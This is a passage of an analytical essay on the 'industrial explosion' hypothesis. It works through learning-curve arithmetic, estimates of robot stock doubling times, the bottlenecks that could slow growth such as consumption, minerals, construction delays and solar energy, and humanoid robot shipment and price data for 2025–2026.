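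At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of the stock of robots raises its growth rate by 25%, so the next doubling takes 20% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64. Infinitely many doublings take five years in total. In general, the total is the first doubling time divided by the learning rate.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Time for 10 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
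|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 7% | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| No learning | 0% | 10 years | Never |

Hadshar and Davidson think one to five doublings are likely. The figure of three comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole economy, and the figure of one comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data for it. Hadshar and Davidson also list Moore's law, at 0.2 doublings. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggests about two for Moore's law, but that figure is in doublings of production, while the 0.2 is in doublings of research effort.

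The equation reaches infinity in year five, so it must fail before then. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10^14 robots, each using 100 watts like a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots takes 30 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the stock would get there about two days before the end of the five years, with more than 10,000 robots for every person. A robot that cost $100,000 at the start would then cost $124. By comparison, solar panels went through 21 doublings in 43 years. The calculation doesn't show whether the equation would fail after three doublings or after twenty.

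### The first doubling

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Hadshar and Davidson make two estimates of how long a doubling would take in an automated industry. One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that added value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. They think AI management could reduce this to one year.

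The second estimate starts from a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay back a cost of $100,000 in five months. But new factories are expensive and slow to build, so Hadshar and Davidson lengthen the estimate to about a year too, though they end their appendix with a looser estimate of "a few years".

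Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure using more detailed data from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables indicate how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of them, and so how fast the whole system could expand. With robots in place of workers, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Hadshar and Davidson credit Binder with pointing them to their first method.

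Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, with no learning curve, so b is 0 and growth settles at a steady rate. Output would still grow a thousandfold in ten years, so an industrial explosion could transform the world without lasting acceleration. Growth would accelerate temporarily at the start, while automated industry grew from almost nothing to a large share of the economy. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

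### What could slow the loop

Both estimates of one year assume that all output goes into more machines. People now consume about four fifths of output. A co-author acknowledged in a comment on the post that doublings would take five times as long if this share stayed the same. At a 20% learning rate, the infinite series of doublings would take 25 years instead of five. Growth would still accelerate, because a constant reinvested share changes only K. It would stop accelerating if the reinvested share fell by 20% or more with each doubling. Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and expects competition between countries and companies to keep the share high.

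The learning rate may also be too high. The wartime evidence suggests that production causes only about half of a measured fall in cost, and that the rest comes with time. If the stock doubles every year or faster, little time passes per doubling, so time would contribute little to the fall. Counting only the half that production causes would lower a measured learning rate of 20% to about 11%, and the series would take more than nine years. AI researchers might make up the difference by speeding up the improvements that otherwise come with time. Hadshar and Davidson think it roughly reasonable to assume that research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

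Some inputs may not get cheaper. The cost of minerals has fallen almost not at all over the long run, and the supply of land is fixed. If 10% of a robot's original cost never falls, growth can become at most ten times as fast, and the doubling time levels off at about five weeks. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. If learning made everything else a hundred times cheaper, mining would be half of the remaining cost, but by then the stock of robots would be doubling every week.

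Construction time is a more immediate problem. One commenter noted that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and study, almost two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of building. An author replied that a three-year wait doesn't mean a three-year doubling time, because builders could multiply the number of mines by eight in each three-year cycle. This is true, but unfinished mines and factories produce nothing. If every machine took a year to enter service, a stock of machines that would otherwise double in 12 months would take 19. A tenfold fall in cost would then shorten the doubling time to five and a half months, compared with five weeks if there were no delay. A fixed delay also rules out a finite-time singularity, as it does for generations of AI.

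Another commenter argued that solar power sets a hard limit on the doubling time, because a panel takes one to four years to generate the energy that went into making it. If panels put all their energy into making more panels, their number would double in about 0.7 times that period, or eight months to almost three years. Someone replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The limit could therefore be much lower for other technology than for today's panels. Binder estimates that giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's production costs.

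Hadshar and Davidson use animals to estimate the maximum rate at which robots could multiply. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. At a 20% learning rate, robots would match the rats after ten doublings, or about four and a half years. They call such rates an upper bound in their post, but one of them withdrew the phrase when a reader objected that engineers might outdo evolution. Robots might also fall short of these rates, since they would need to be able to rebuild an economy, which fruit flies can't do.

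### Would smarter designers steepen the curve?

These calculations assume that AI would improve robots along the same kind of learning curve that people would. One commenter expected a steeper curve, because a superintelligent designer would need fewer experiments. An author answered that such a designer might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would shift the curve without making it steeper. In that case, AI would need to build 10 billion robots to make the progress people would make with 100 billion, but each later doubling of the total built would bring the same percentage gain as it would for people.

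Under Wright's law, ten times as much experience multiplies the cost by 10^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, this would cut the cost by 52% at once and shorten the five-year series to 2.4 years. If the learning rate rose from 20% to 40% instead, the series would take 2.5 years. The two views can therefore imply almost the same date, although the jump in experience brings its gains sooner.

The author's main objection was that a steeper curve has extreme consequences. If the learning rate were 40% for AI and 20% for people, then to match the cost AI reached after ten doublings, people would have to build more than 7,000 times as many robots as AI had. That ratio would keep growing, and the author saw no reason why it should. The commenter replied that modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author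 conceded that AI might also find better ways to learn, and that if these arrived gradually, they could look like a permanently steeper curve.

They discussed a third possibility, that intelligence determines where the curve flattens. Ten-year-olds who built robots might never get the cost below some high level, however many they made. The minimum cost may be lower for adults, and lower still for AI.

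In the search models behind Wright's law, trying more random changes per robot shifts the learning curve, while predicting which changes will work could make it steeper. The commenter also predicted that learning rates would differ between car companies. Rates of improvement differed between wartime shipyards, but Japanese memory chip makers learned no faster than their rivals. None of this evidence involves differences in ability as large as the one in dispute.

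### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* covers the first year of mass production. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint data reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Other counts are much higher. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes a Chinese industry body's figure of over 40,000 for China in the first half of the year, when Counterpoint counted 22,000 worldwide.

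Small robots may explain much of the gap. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in that half-year, of which 921 were full-size. Counterpoint credits UBTECH with about a thousand.

By Counterpoint's figures, the number of modern humanoids has been doubling every five or six months, faster than the industrial explosion's starting pace. But humanoid manufacturing is one small industry that can buy parts and machinery from the rest of the economy, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast the whole system could copy itself.

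Hadshar and Davidson found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, but the prospectus of Unitree, another Chinese maker, allows a rough estimate. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold 2,403 robot dogs in 2022 at an average of 38,600 yuan, and more than 30,000 over the period the prospectus covers. In the first nine months of 2025 the average price was 27,200 yuan, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?*. On these figures, the price fell about 9% each time cumulative sales doubled. Including dogs sold before 2022 would raise this estimate somewhat, and costs may have fallen faster than prices.

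Unitree's humanoid robots sold for nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023, when the company sold five, and for an average of 167,600 yuan over nine months of 2025. Its total sales had reached 5,632 by the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The price fell by about 12% with each doubling of total sales, partly because Unitree added smaller models. That rate is well below ARK's 50%.

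Few humanoids do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts over 60% of shipments in entertainment, research and data collection, and 13%, or about 3,000 robots, in manufacturing. At UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, which opened in September 2026, robots help make robots by unstacking, loading and carrying goods alongside human staff. The plant can finish a robot every ten minutes, so its planned 10,000 a year would take about 1,700 hours, less than one ordinary shift a day. The industry blog Xpert.Digital reports that people at another Chinese plant still wire the electronics and clamp finished robots into test harnesses by hand.

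UBTECH's robots are also slow. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) quotes a company manager as saying they are 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. UBTECH's full-size robots bring in about $95,000 each. By the same calculation, a robot at that price and 40% productivity would need 11 months of nonstop work to pay for itself, before repairs, power and supervision.

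A plant that robots ran alone would still buy motors, batteries and chips from factories that employ people. Binder argues that robots needn't do every task, because if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold without more workers. By the same reasoning, if robots did a tenth of the work, output could grow by only 11%.
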